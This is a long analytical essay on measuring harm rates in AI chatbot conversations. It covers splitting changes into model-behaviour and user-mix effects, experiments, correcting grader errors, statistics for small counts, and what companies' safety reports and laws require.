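The new model caused the whole fall in the company's own harm rate, because the users would have stayed if the company had kept the old version. But that rate covers only conversations on the company's service, and the missing half a million may have moved to another provider. If the other chatbot is as harmful in personal conversations as the old model was, 2,000 of those conversations would be harmful. The total across both services would be 5,100, so the new model would have prevented 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 3,000.

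If the same users had stayed with the stricter model, the total would have been 4,100. Their departure therefore caused 1,000 additional harmful conversations, yet it lowered the company's reported rate from 41 to 32.6 per 100,000. If the other provider's harm rate in these conversations were above 600 per 100,000, the stricter model would have increased the total harm. If the users instead gave up on chatbots, the total would be 3,100, and whether they were better off would depend on where they turned for help.

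Moving to another provider is easy for at least some users. In late 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI chatbot users. Of 170 active users with complete data, 82.4% had used at least two platforms in the previous six months. Content filtering was one of the most common frustrations on every platform, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, attracted users through its content policy. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks, so the general public may switch less readily.

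Someone who uses two chatbots can keep using one for work and take the requests it refuses to the other. The first chatbot's company would see the same account with a safer mix of conversations, so it couldn't tell by following a fixed panel of users that the harm had moved.

### Why the argument from price theory fails

The quantities people buy in shops also respond to prices. Diewert explains that the approach based on formal tests treats prices and quantities as independent, whereas the economic approach assumes that a household chooses its basket in response to prices. The economic case for averaging the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes assumes that the household keeps its costs down by switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper. This switching normally makes the Laspeyres index higher than the Paasche index.

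Chatbot users don't choose their questions this way. If harm were a price, the stricter model would have made personal conversations cheaper, and a cost-minimising buyer would have had more of them. Instead, half of them disappeared. As a result, the Laspeyres behaviour index, 0.672, is below the Paasche index, 0.756, the reverse of the usual order. The original chatbot example had the usual order, 0.792 and 0.775, only because personal conversations happened to grow as they became safer. Some users may even want replies that the grader labels harmful, such as agreement with a delusion. Neither the limits from price theory nor the proof that Fisher's index is superlative applies to people who behave like this.

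Two other arguments for the formula still hold, because neither depends on motives. The old and new mixes both describe real users, so a symmetric average of the two results still makes sense, as *CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2021) argues for shopping baskets. The two indexes also still multiply exactly to the total change. But neither argument helps explain why the mix changed.

### Accounting and causation

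Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, offer a way to write down what is missing. In their framework, the population that a model θ meets in period t is

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here D(θ) is the part of the population that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that outside events determine, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on Pₜ. Lee and Zrnic also define a "decoupled" risk, which is the risk of one model on the population that another model produced. This corresponds to the cross rate R(a, b).

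For harm rates, the framework shows that the new mix has two sources. R(0, 1) pairs the old model with users whom the new model may have attracted or driven away. To find the new model's full effect, one needs a different rate: the harm rate that the old model would have had in period 1, with the users it would have had by then. Call this rate C. The total change then splits into

R(1, 1) / R(0, 0) = [C / R(0, 0)] × [R(1, 1) / C]

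The first factor is the effect of outside events, and the second is the full effect of replacing the model, including any resulting change in who uses it. The company can't observe C once it has moved everyone to the new model.

In the original chatbot example, personal conversations grew from 10% to 20% of traffic. The table shows three possible values for their share had the old model stayed in use. In the middle row, coding would have been 55% of traffic and general writing 30%.

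| Personal share if the old model had stayed | C, per 100,000 | Full effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 1.270 |
| 15% | 80.5 | 0.963 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.775 |

In the first row, the new model attracted all the additional personal conversations and so raised the harm rate by 27%. In the last row, those conversations would have come anyway, and the new model lowered the rate by 22.5%. The observed shares and rates are the same in every row, so Fisher's indexes are always 0.783 and 1.622. The Claude feedback data that Sharma and colleagues studied have the same ambiguity.

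The full effect can be split once more:

R(1, 1) / C = [R(0, 1) / C] × [R(1, 1) / R(0, 1)]

The last factor, 0.775 in the middle row, is the Paasche behaviour index. The factor before it, 1.242, is the effect that the new model had by changing its users. The behaviour index has a limited causal meaning if a company measures it by running both models on the same prompts, since only the model differs between the runs. The mix index has no such meaning, because it combines the users whom the model attracted or drove away with those who came or left for other reasons. A company therefore can't use this index to show that the whole mix effect is "external".

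### Experiments that could separate the causes

To estimate C, a company has to keep some people on the old model while others use the new one. The most direct way is to assign users at random and keep each on the same model for weeks or months. Outside events then affect both groups equally, and the harm rate in the old model's group estimates C for existing users. Assigning each conversation separately would be less useful, because a user put off by the new model would also use the old one less.

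*The Online Laboratory* (2010) warns that an experiment is biased if different kinds of people drop out of each group, and suggests discouraging them from leaving. Here the departures are part of the effect, so the company should let them happen and count harmful conversations for everyone it assigned, including those who left. If it split the users in the stricter-model example equally, the old model's group would have 3,050 harmful conversations and the new model's group 1,550, a ratio of 0.508. Dividing each count by the group's remaining conversations gives the ratio of the harm rates, 0.535. The first conversations after assignment can provide a separate estimate of behaviour on a common mix, because neither model has had time to drive anyone away.

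Short trials give too much weight to frequent users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day is sure to appear in a one-day trial, while someone who uses it on one day a week has a one-in-seven chance. According to *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019), doubling the length of a trial usually only halves this bias. People may also need time to learn what a new model will refuse. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) recommends longer experiments when users adapt gradually, but notes that seasonal changes can distort estimates of how much they have learned.

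Even a long trial can't measure how the new model's reputation affects who comes to the chatbot. A company can randomise newcomers only when they arrive, and by then they may have heard that the chatbot has become kinder. Studies that recruit their own participants also can't show which people a warmer chatbot would attract. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, used a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people to study how chatbot use affects loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots.

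Testing a refusal policy also raises an ethical problem because, as Kireyev points out, it means deliberately answering risky prompts that the company would otherwise refuse. Businesses that build products on another company's model often can't run such a test, because they don't control what the model refuses. Kireyev's method avoids both problems by using existing logs, but it follows users only as far as their next message.

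A held-back group, a small random set of users who stay on the old model after everyone else has moved, can show effects that take longer to appear. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, recommends such groups when people may respond differently over time, but reports that most run for a long time without anyone learning anything from them. A safety team should therefore decide in advance what it will measure and when it will stop, especially if it believes the old model is more dangerous. The team, not the users, must also decide who is in the group. The people who went back to GPT-4o after August 2025 couldn't serve as a held-back group, because they had chosen the model for the qualities whose effects the company would want to measure.

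Staggered releases can capture some of the newcomers that individual assignment misses. A company could release the new model in one group of countries a few months before another, choosing the groups at random if possible. Suppose both groups start with a harm rate of 61, and the rate rises to 77.5 where the new model is available and to 80.5 where it isn't. The second figure estimates C, so the full effect is 77.5/80.5 = 0.963, including the effect of any newcomers the model attracted during those months. But news about the model spreads between countries, and an election or a disaster in one group could produce the same difference. With only a few countries in each group, it would be hard to rule out such an event as the cause.

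None of the three designs can track people once they take their requests to another provider. A study could follow them if it recruited people before the release and collected their histories from every chatbot they used, but they would have to agree to share the conversations they might most want to hide.

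## Errors in the harm labels and small counts

All the rates in these experiments and formulas come from a grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and 50 of every 100,000 replies are truly harmful. It flags 45 of the harmful replies and about 100 of the 99,950 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 145 per 100,000, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless.

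If a new model halves the true rate to 25, the grader flags 22.5 harmful replies and still about 100 harmless ones. The measured rate falls to 122.5, so a 50% improvement looks like about 16%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It shows that when harm is rare, false positives can distort the measured rate far more than misses. Missing half of the harmful items can at most halve the rate, but false positives can multiply it many times over.

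Williams and colleagues measured a harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so their grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.063% of harmless replies. But if it wrongly flagged half that share, half of the measured rate would come from false positives.

### What grader errors do to the two indexes

The table shows the original chatbot example recalculated with three imperfect graders. The true harm rate in that example rose from 61 to 77.5. The last two graders have no false positives.

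| Grader | Behaviour index | Mix index | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.783 | 1.622 | 1.270 |
| Catches 90% of harmful replies, flags 0.1% of harmless ones | 0.910 | 1.205 | 1.096 |
| Catches 90% in coding and writing, 50% in personal conversations | 0.799 | 1.472 | 1.176 |
| Catches 90% of the old model's harmful replies, 60% of the new model's | 0.522 | 1.622 | 0.847 |

Uniform false positives add about 100 to each of the four rates, which pulls both indexes towards 1. Bennet's differences change less, from −17.6 to −15.8 for behaviour and from +34.1 to +30.7 for the mix, because the added amount mostly cancels in the subtraction. Uniform misses distort only the differences, as explained earlier.

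When the grader's sensitivity varies by category, the behaviour index is still an average of the true changes within categories, but with the wrong weights, so the variation affects it little. The mix index is affected more, because the grader understates how risky personal conversations are.

Errors that differ between models are the most serious. If the new model's harmful replies are subtler, the grader may miss so many of them that the company reports a 15% fall in its harm rate when the rate actually rose by 27%. These errors don't affect the mix index because each of its ratios compares two rates for the same model. If errors vary by both model and category, both indexes can be wrong.

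*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety graders validated on one model's outputs are less reliable on other models', and that some categories of harm are harder to judge than others. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind.

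### Correcting the rates

If a company knows its grader's error rates, it can work backwards to the true harm rate. Write M for the measured rate, T for the true rate, a for sensitivity and b for specificity. Flagged replies are either harmful ones that the grader caught or harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

M = aT + (1 − b)(1 − T)

Solving for T gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

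T = (M + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the opening example this is (0.00145 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.0005, or 50 per 100,000.

The difficulty is knowing b precisely enough. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women, of whom 5.3% tested positive. The corrected figure was 2.4%, but its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, was 3.7 percentage points. Their estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 uninfected people. The squared standard error is approximately

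[M(1 − M)/n + a(1 − a)T²/m + b(1 − b)(1 − T)²/h] / (a + b − 1)²

where n is the number of replies graded, and m and h are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies used to measure the grader's errors. When T is tiny, the middle term almost vanishes and the last one dominates. Suppose a company grades 200,000 replies and measures specificity on 10,000 harmless ones, of which the grader wrongly flags about ten. The corrected rate of 50 then has a standard error of about 36.

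The corrected rate can be negative, which means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the measured rate. Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Resampling, described below, gives a better interval.

Correcting two models' rates with the same grader error rates can be worse than not correcting them. When Fiedler did this in the biology comparison, Gemma 3's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The formula divides by a + b − 1, which was only 0.09 for the grader on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the correction greatly magnified the mismatch in error rates. A company should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each model, and for each risky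 category if possible, then correct all the rates before calculating either index.

#### Combining machine and human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The company takes the average machine label and adds a correction, which is the average human label minus the average machine label in a random sample that people have checked. Suppose people check 20,000 of the 200,000 replies and find 10 harmful, while the grader flags 29 of the same 20,000. The correction is (10 − 29) / 20,000, or −95 per 100,000, which lowers the estimate from the grader's 145 per 100,000 to 50. This works even if the grader is badly biased, provided the human labels are right and the checked replies are a random sample of the same traffic.

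In this example, however, the estimate's standard error is about 25 per 100,000, against 16 for the human labels alone. The machine labels make the estimate worse because most flags are false. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the machine labels a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average machine label on unchecked replies) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on checked replies

At λ = 0 the method uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original version. The best λ here is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 14. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method with separate human labels for each model put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, which is the right direction but about three times the true gap.

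Using the grader's flags to choose which replies people check is more efficient. If people check all 290 flagged replies and a random 20,000 of the others, they should find about 90 harmful replies in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is 90/200,000 + 1/20,000, which is again 50 per 100,000, but its standard error is only about 7 per 100,000.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) support this general approach in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They grouped AI responses by automatic score, sampled from every group and averaged the human labels. In their main tests, on human preferences and on whether cited evidence supports an answer, adding the best fixed correction of the kind above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5%. They also warn that concentrating human labels where the scores look uncertain can make the estimate worse if outcomes vary among responses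 with confident scores. If a grader misses a whole type of harm, it will leave those replies unflagged, so people must keep checking a good number of unflagged replies.

Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the grader's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real change. That seems sensible for a daily chart, since a noisy correction can add more error than it removes. In the opening example, false positives are nearly 70% of the measured rate, so a correction would be essential.

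### When the grader changes

American mortality statistics went through a change of this kind in 1999, when a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases took effect. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) classified a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both the old and new rules. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under the new rules by the number under the old. The final ratios, listed on the CDC's reference page *Comparability ratio*, include 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. The second ratio is below 1 because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as the consequence of another condition. Without an adjustment, the rule change alone would have made deaths from influenza and pneumonia appear to drop by 30%.

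A company can similarly label one period's conversations with both graders, so that each link in a chain-linked series needs only one grader. If the grader changes after period 5, the old grader supplies all four rates for the link from period 4 to 5, and the new grader supplies all four for the link from 5 to 6. If the two graders' rates differ by a constant factor, that factor cancels within each link.

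To adjust the published harm rates themselves, the company has to multiply the old figures by a ratio, which is less reliable. Suppose the true rate is 50, and a better grader, with 95% sensitivity and 99.98% specificity, gives 67.5 where the old one gave 145. The ratio is then 67.5/145, or 0.466. If the true rate was 100 in an earlier period, the old grader gave 190. Multiplying that by the ratio gives 88, but the new grader would have given 115. The ratio fails because the number of false positives stays almost constant while true harm changes. Anderson and colleagues advise using such ratios "with prudence", and CDC warns that a national ratio may not suit particular age or ethnic groups. If the company has kept the old conversations, relabelling them all with the new grader is safer.

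Newer graders aren't reliably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished between them. Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could align its versions. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before switching graders. If the new grader no longer separates good items from bad ones, the company should reject it. If it ranks items differently, the company should rescore them. If only the average score has changed, an adjustment is enough. For rare harms, the test calls would have to include many known harmful replies.

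A provider may also update a grader without notice. Li (*Who Drifted*, 2026) proposes regularly rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. Because the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. With 200 anchors, Li's method detected a real version change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of runs without a change. But rescoring old anchors can't show that the grader misjudges a new model's style, so the company needs fresh human labels after each release.

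#### Changes in format and inputs

A measurement can change even when the grader stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same test questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models' safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two formats, partly because the formats required different scoring methods. Replacing the language-model grader with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A company that changes its test format or how it counts refusals should treat this as a change of grader.

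Automatic monitoring of the grader's inputs is of limited help. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, but a change in the mix of prompts can trigger it even if the classifier is as accurate as before. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

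Leong also found that graders which reason before answering can run out of tokens (short pieces of text) before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score in 100 attempts each, and software may record a default score when this happens. OpenAI's o3, one of the three, needed 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but 117 for harmful prompts with attack text added. If the default means "harmless", a tight limit could hide the cases that matter most, so companies should count failed gradings separately.

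### How far chance can move a small count

A rate of 5 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 conversations is based on about ten harmful ones. Even with a perfect grader, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. The approximate formula that Dobi and colleagues use for planning, the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate / sample size), gives 1.9 to 8.1. The formula is adequate for choosing a sample size, but its interval is too symmetric for a count this small.

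Comparisons are less certain still. If two equally large samples contain x and y harmful conversations, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is

(y / x) × exp[±1.96 × √(1/x + 1/y)]

If the count rises from 10 to 20, the ratio is 2.0 and the interval runs from 0.94 to 4.27, so even an apparent doubling is compatible with no change. A 20% fall would be distinguishable from chance only if the counts were at least about 174 and 139. At a harm rate of 5 per 100,000, counts that large require roughly 3.5 million conversations in each period.

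The original chatbot has more harmful conversations to count. A sample of 200,000 conversations would contain 122 in period 0 and 155 in period 1. If the company knows the shares of traffic exactly from its logs, the behaviour index of 0.783 has an interval of about 0.62 to 1.00, so the evidence that the model improved is only just convincing. The mix index of 1.622 has a much narrower interval, 1.56 to 1.69, because its ratios use the same category harm rates in the numerator and denominator, so chance errors in those rates largely cancel.

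Pooling days into weeks or quarters also reduces noise. Pinterest, for example, compares seven-day averages. But Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling problems and shifts in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and larger samples can't remove either of these causes.

#### Resampling users

These intervals treat every harmful conversation as an independent event, but one user may have several. If one user had six of ten harmful conversations and four others had one each, the ten carry about as much information as 10² / (6² + 4 × 1²) = 2.5 independent ones.

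The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, can account for this if it draws users instead of conversations:

1. Draw users at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original. Keep all of a user's conversations together, including those from both periods.
2. Redraw the human-checked labels in the same way and re-estimate the grader's error rates.
3. Recalculate the categories' rates and shares, the correction and both indexes.
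4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same design to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. It resamples whole papers, redraws the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, and then applies Rogan and Gladen's correction. Resampling should also keep both models' replies to a re-run prompt together, as Fiedler advises for comparing models.

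#### Oversampling risky conversations

A company can also make its estimates more precise without adding labels by sampling risky conversations more heavily and weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the chatbot's maker drew a third of its 200,000 conversations from each category, the interval for the behaviour index would narrow from 0.62–1.00 to 0.65–0.95.

Pinterest samples items using a risk score for each one instead of fixed categories. This made harmful items 6 to 11 times as common in its samples as they were when it sampled by number of views alone. An outdated risk score widened the intervals in simulations but didn't bias the estimate. Very aggressive oversampling made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did, because a few harmful items with low risk scores received very large weights.

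#### Zero counts

If a sample of n conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200,000 conversations, this is 1.5 per 100,000. The limit is higher if the grader misses harmful replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that reported no defects in one set of conversations, although it could recognise only about a fifth of the types of defect. If a grader caught only 20% of individual harmful replies, the limit would be 7.5 per 100,000.

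If a category has no harmful conversations, the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in its harm rate, because every resample also contains none. One remedy is to merge the category with another of similar risk. Another is to draw the category's count from a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the observed count plus ½. When the observed count is zero, 95% of the draws lie between almost 0 and about 2.5.

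A count of zero can be informative when compared with an earlier count. Suppose harmful conversations fall from ten to none in samples of equal size. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the ten would have been equally likely to occur in either period, and the chance that all ten occurred in the first would be 1 in 1,024. The same reasoning gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.45 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, so the company can report a fall of at least 55%, provided the grader and its error rates haven't changed.

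## What a periodic safety report would have to publish

A company's safety team can calculate a behaviour index from its own logs, but regulators, researchers and users have only the figures the company publishes. The regular reports from OpenAI and Anthropic consist mainly of counts, which can't be used to separate the effects of changes in model behaviour from those of changes in users.

### Referrals, bans and reports

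On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave neither an earlier figure for comparison nor the number of users or conversations behind the referrals. Even if it had given both, the number of referrals would still reflect what users wrote and what staff decided rather than how ChatGPT replied.

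OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, but the company hasn't listed the metrics. Before-and-after comparisons will be awkward because OpenAI planned to start changing ChatGPT's rules towards the end of that period. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past attacks, withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, and end some conversations that fixate on violence. The first two changes affect the model's answers. Ending a conversation also removes the risky messages that would have followed, which changes the mix of messages. OpenAI has strengthened its age estimates too, which will move some accounts from the adult category to the teenage one, so a harm rate for teenagers would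 cover different accounts before and after the move.

Anthropic has a longer series on its Transparency Hub, with editions from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 (4%) |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 (3%) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 (3%) |
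| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year, but we can't tell from these numbers whether people misused Claude more. The first two editions describe bans for breaking the Usage Policy. Later editions also include bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so some banned users may have done nothing harmful. Appeals also succeeded more often, which suggests that more of the bans were mistakes, although people with good cases may have become more likely to appeal.

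Anthropic's child-safety figures have a similar problem. It reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. In between, it added classifiers to its existing method, which compares uploads with a database of known images. For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and the total was 15,079. The latest edition gives the number from each detection method, including 12,614 from matching known images, and if Anthropic keeps doing so, readers can follow one method over time. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for the same six months. Neither company gives the number of uploads it checked, and these figures mostly concern what users do rather than what the models write.

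### The claim of 65% to 80% fewer bad responses

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. The estimates come from real use, and OpenAI doesn't say that it held the prompts fixed. Around the same time, it had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

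OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) holds the prompts fixed by scoring the August and October versions of the model on the same test sets.

| Subject | Fall in failures in real use | Failures on test prompts, August | Failures on test prompts, October | Fall on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 65% | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
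| Self-harm: intent | 65% for self-harm as a whole | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

The test results do compare the models' behaviour, but on an unusual mix of prompts. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it wrote the first two for this launch. Selecting cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. For example, two equally good models might each fail 10% of prompts, independently and at random. On a test made up only of prompts the first model failed, the second would fail just 10% and would appear 90% better.

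Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, but they compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the August version of GPT-5. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings. Readers therefore have good evidence that the October model was better on hard prompts, but can't tell how much of the 65% to 80% reduction came from the model. To find out, OpenAI could have run the August model on a sample of October's sensitive conversations, much as it later did in its deployment simulations.

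### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to report annually from July 2027. They must give the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

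The count has no denominator, so it would grow with the number of users even if nothing else changed. It could also rise because the chatbot had improved and was recognising people in need of help whom it had previously missed. The statute limits the report to the listed information, so an operator that wanted to add its number of conversations would have to publish it elsewhere.

An earlier draft would have required more informative reports. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 version required separate counts of how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject. If the second count had grown much faster than the first, that would have suggested a change in the chatbot's behaviour. The draft also required regular independent audits. A coalition of trade groups objected that reporting and audits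 would add significant costs for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The final law includes neither the two counts nor the audits.

Adam's Law, which covers children's use of companion chatbots, brought back audits in September 2026 (text in CalMatters, 2026). From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. If the assessment shows an increased risk, an independent audit must also take place before release. Deciding whether the risk has increased means comparing two versions, but the provision doesn't specify for which users. The chatbot whose behaviour index was 0.6 on the old mix of users and 1.4 on the new one could need an audit or not, depending on which mix is used.

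In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires reports on content moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that are subject to the law, and Anthropic notes that the official templates don't always suit such a service. The templates concern action against content and accounts, whereas a harm rate would measure Claude's replies.

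Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) takes a different approach. It notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and recommends a public system for reporting failures. Such a system might reveal new kinds of harm early, but its counts would again need denominators.

### Prevalence on Facebook and Instagram

Meta publishes a figure closer to a harm rate for Facebook and Instagram. Like Pinterest, it estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) comes out twice a year, with figures for each quarter.

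Prevalence still combines users' behaviour with the company's. It can rise because people post more violent material or because Meta removes less of it. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes a period when Meta had stopped looking proactively for most kinds of violation and was removing much less content. Meta attributed one increase to an unspecified "spike" in violations in March. Both the policy and the users may have contributed, but prevalence can't be used to work out how much of the rise came from each.

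Meta discloses changes of method. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta attributed this "largely" to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Readers need to know how much of the rise came from these changes. Meta could measure this by having reviewers label the same quarter's sample under the old and new procedures, as American statisticians did with death certificates.

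Meta also revises old figures. Its *Corrections and adjustments* lists a revision for violent content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, from between 0.05% and 0.06% of views to about 0.07%. That is an increase of 17% to 40%, larger than many of the changes a safety report would be meant to explain.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces another change of grader, with AI tools helping to measure prevalence from the next reports onward. Meta also publishes the precision of its enforcement, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but this measures mistakes in acting on content, so it can't replace the error rate of the labels behind the prevalence figures.

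### A minimum table for each period

A chatbot company could publish two small tables containing everything a reader needs to check a Fisher split. The example tables here use the invented chatbot again, in the version where traffic grows from ten to fifteen million conversations. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Period 0 (January–March) | Period 1 (April–June) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version A | Version B |
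| Grader and definition of harm | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| All conversations | 10 million | 15 million |
| Conversations graded | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 | 61 (51–73) | 77.5 (66–91) |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 6,100 | 11,625 |
| Coding: share; rate; harmful ones found | 60%; 10; 12 | 50%; 8; 8 |
| General writing and advice: the same | 30%; 50; 30 | 30%; 45; 27 |
| Personal and emotional: the same | 10%; 400; 80 | 20%; 300; 120 |
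| Cross rate: the other period's model on this mix | 48.3 (41–57) | 100 (83–120) |

| Link from period 0 to period 1, 1 April | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour index | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.783 (0.62–1.00) |
| Mix index | 1.639 | 1.605 | 1.622 (1.56–1.69) |

The intervals assume a perfect grader and no more than one harmful conversation per user. A real report would have to include the grader's error rates, and accounting for them would widen the intervals.

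The number of harmful conversations found is worth including because a rate alone can look more certain than it is. The harm rate in coding appears to have fallen by 20%, but this estimate is based on 12 harmful conversations in one period and eight in the other. The interval for the ratio runs from about 0.33 to 1.96, so the new model's rate could be as low as a third of the old model's or almost twice as high.

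Anyone can recompute the cross rates in this table from the shares and rates. If the company instead measures them by re-running prompts, the measured rates won't exactly match the calculated ones. A large gap would suggest that the conversations within a category had changed or that the test environment differed from production, and the company should then publish both sets. When the grader changes, the table needs one more row showing the same period's harm rate under the old and new graders.

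### Total harm against adjusted harm

With these figures, the company could open its report by saying that its model's behaviour had improved by 22%, even though the number of harmful conversations almost doubled in the same quarter. A calculation about the mix in February would not comfort someone who received a harmful reply in May, and a regulator might reasonably suspect the company of using the index as an excuse.

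Adjusted figures are usually defended on the grounds that they explain the headline figures and don't replace them. For that defence to hold, the report has to lead with the number of harmful conversations and the overall harm rate, and the company must never quote the behaviour index without them. The report also has to include the index, because a company can lower its overall harm rate by adding safe traffic. If the chatbot took on another 15 million coding conversations with a harm rate of 8 per 100,000, its overall rate would fall from 77.5 to 42.75 per 100,000, while the number of harmful conversations rose from 11,625 to 12,825. The behaviour index would be 1.000 and the mix index 0.552, so readers could see that the model hadn't improved.

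The defence is adequate when a school holiday or a frightening news story shifts the mix, but much weaker when the company chose the shift. Suppose the maker of the invented chatbot spent the spring advertising it as a companion for lonely people, and the campaign brought in all of the growth in personal conversations, from one million to three million. The mix index of 1.622 is then largely the result of a business decision, although the word "mix" makes it sound like something outside the company's control.

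At the new model's rate, the two million extra conversations include 6,000 harmful ones. The table is the same whether the people the campaign brought in would otherwise have used a rival chatbot or none. If they would have used a rival with a rate of 400 per 100,000, they would have had 8,000 harmful conversations there, so the campaign prevented 2,000. If they would have used none, the campaign added 6,000, which the company would have to weigh against any comfort the other conversations gave.

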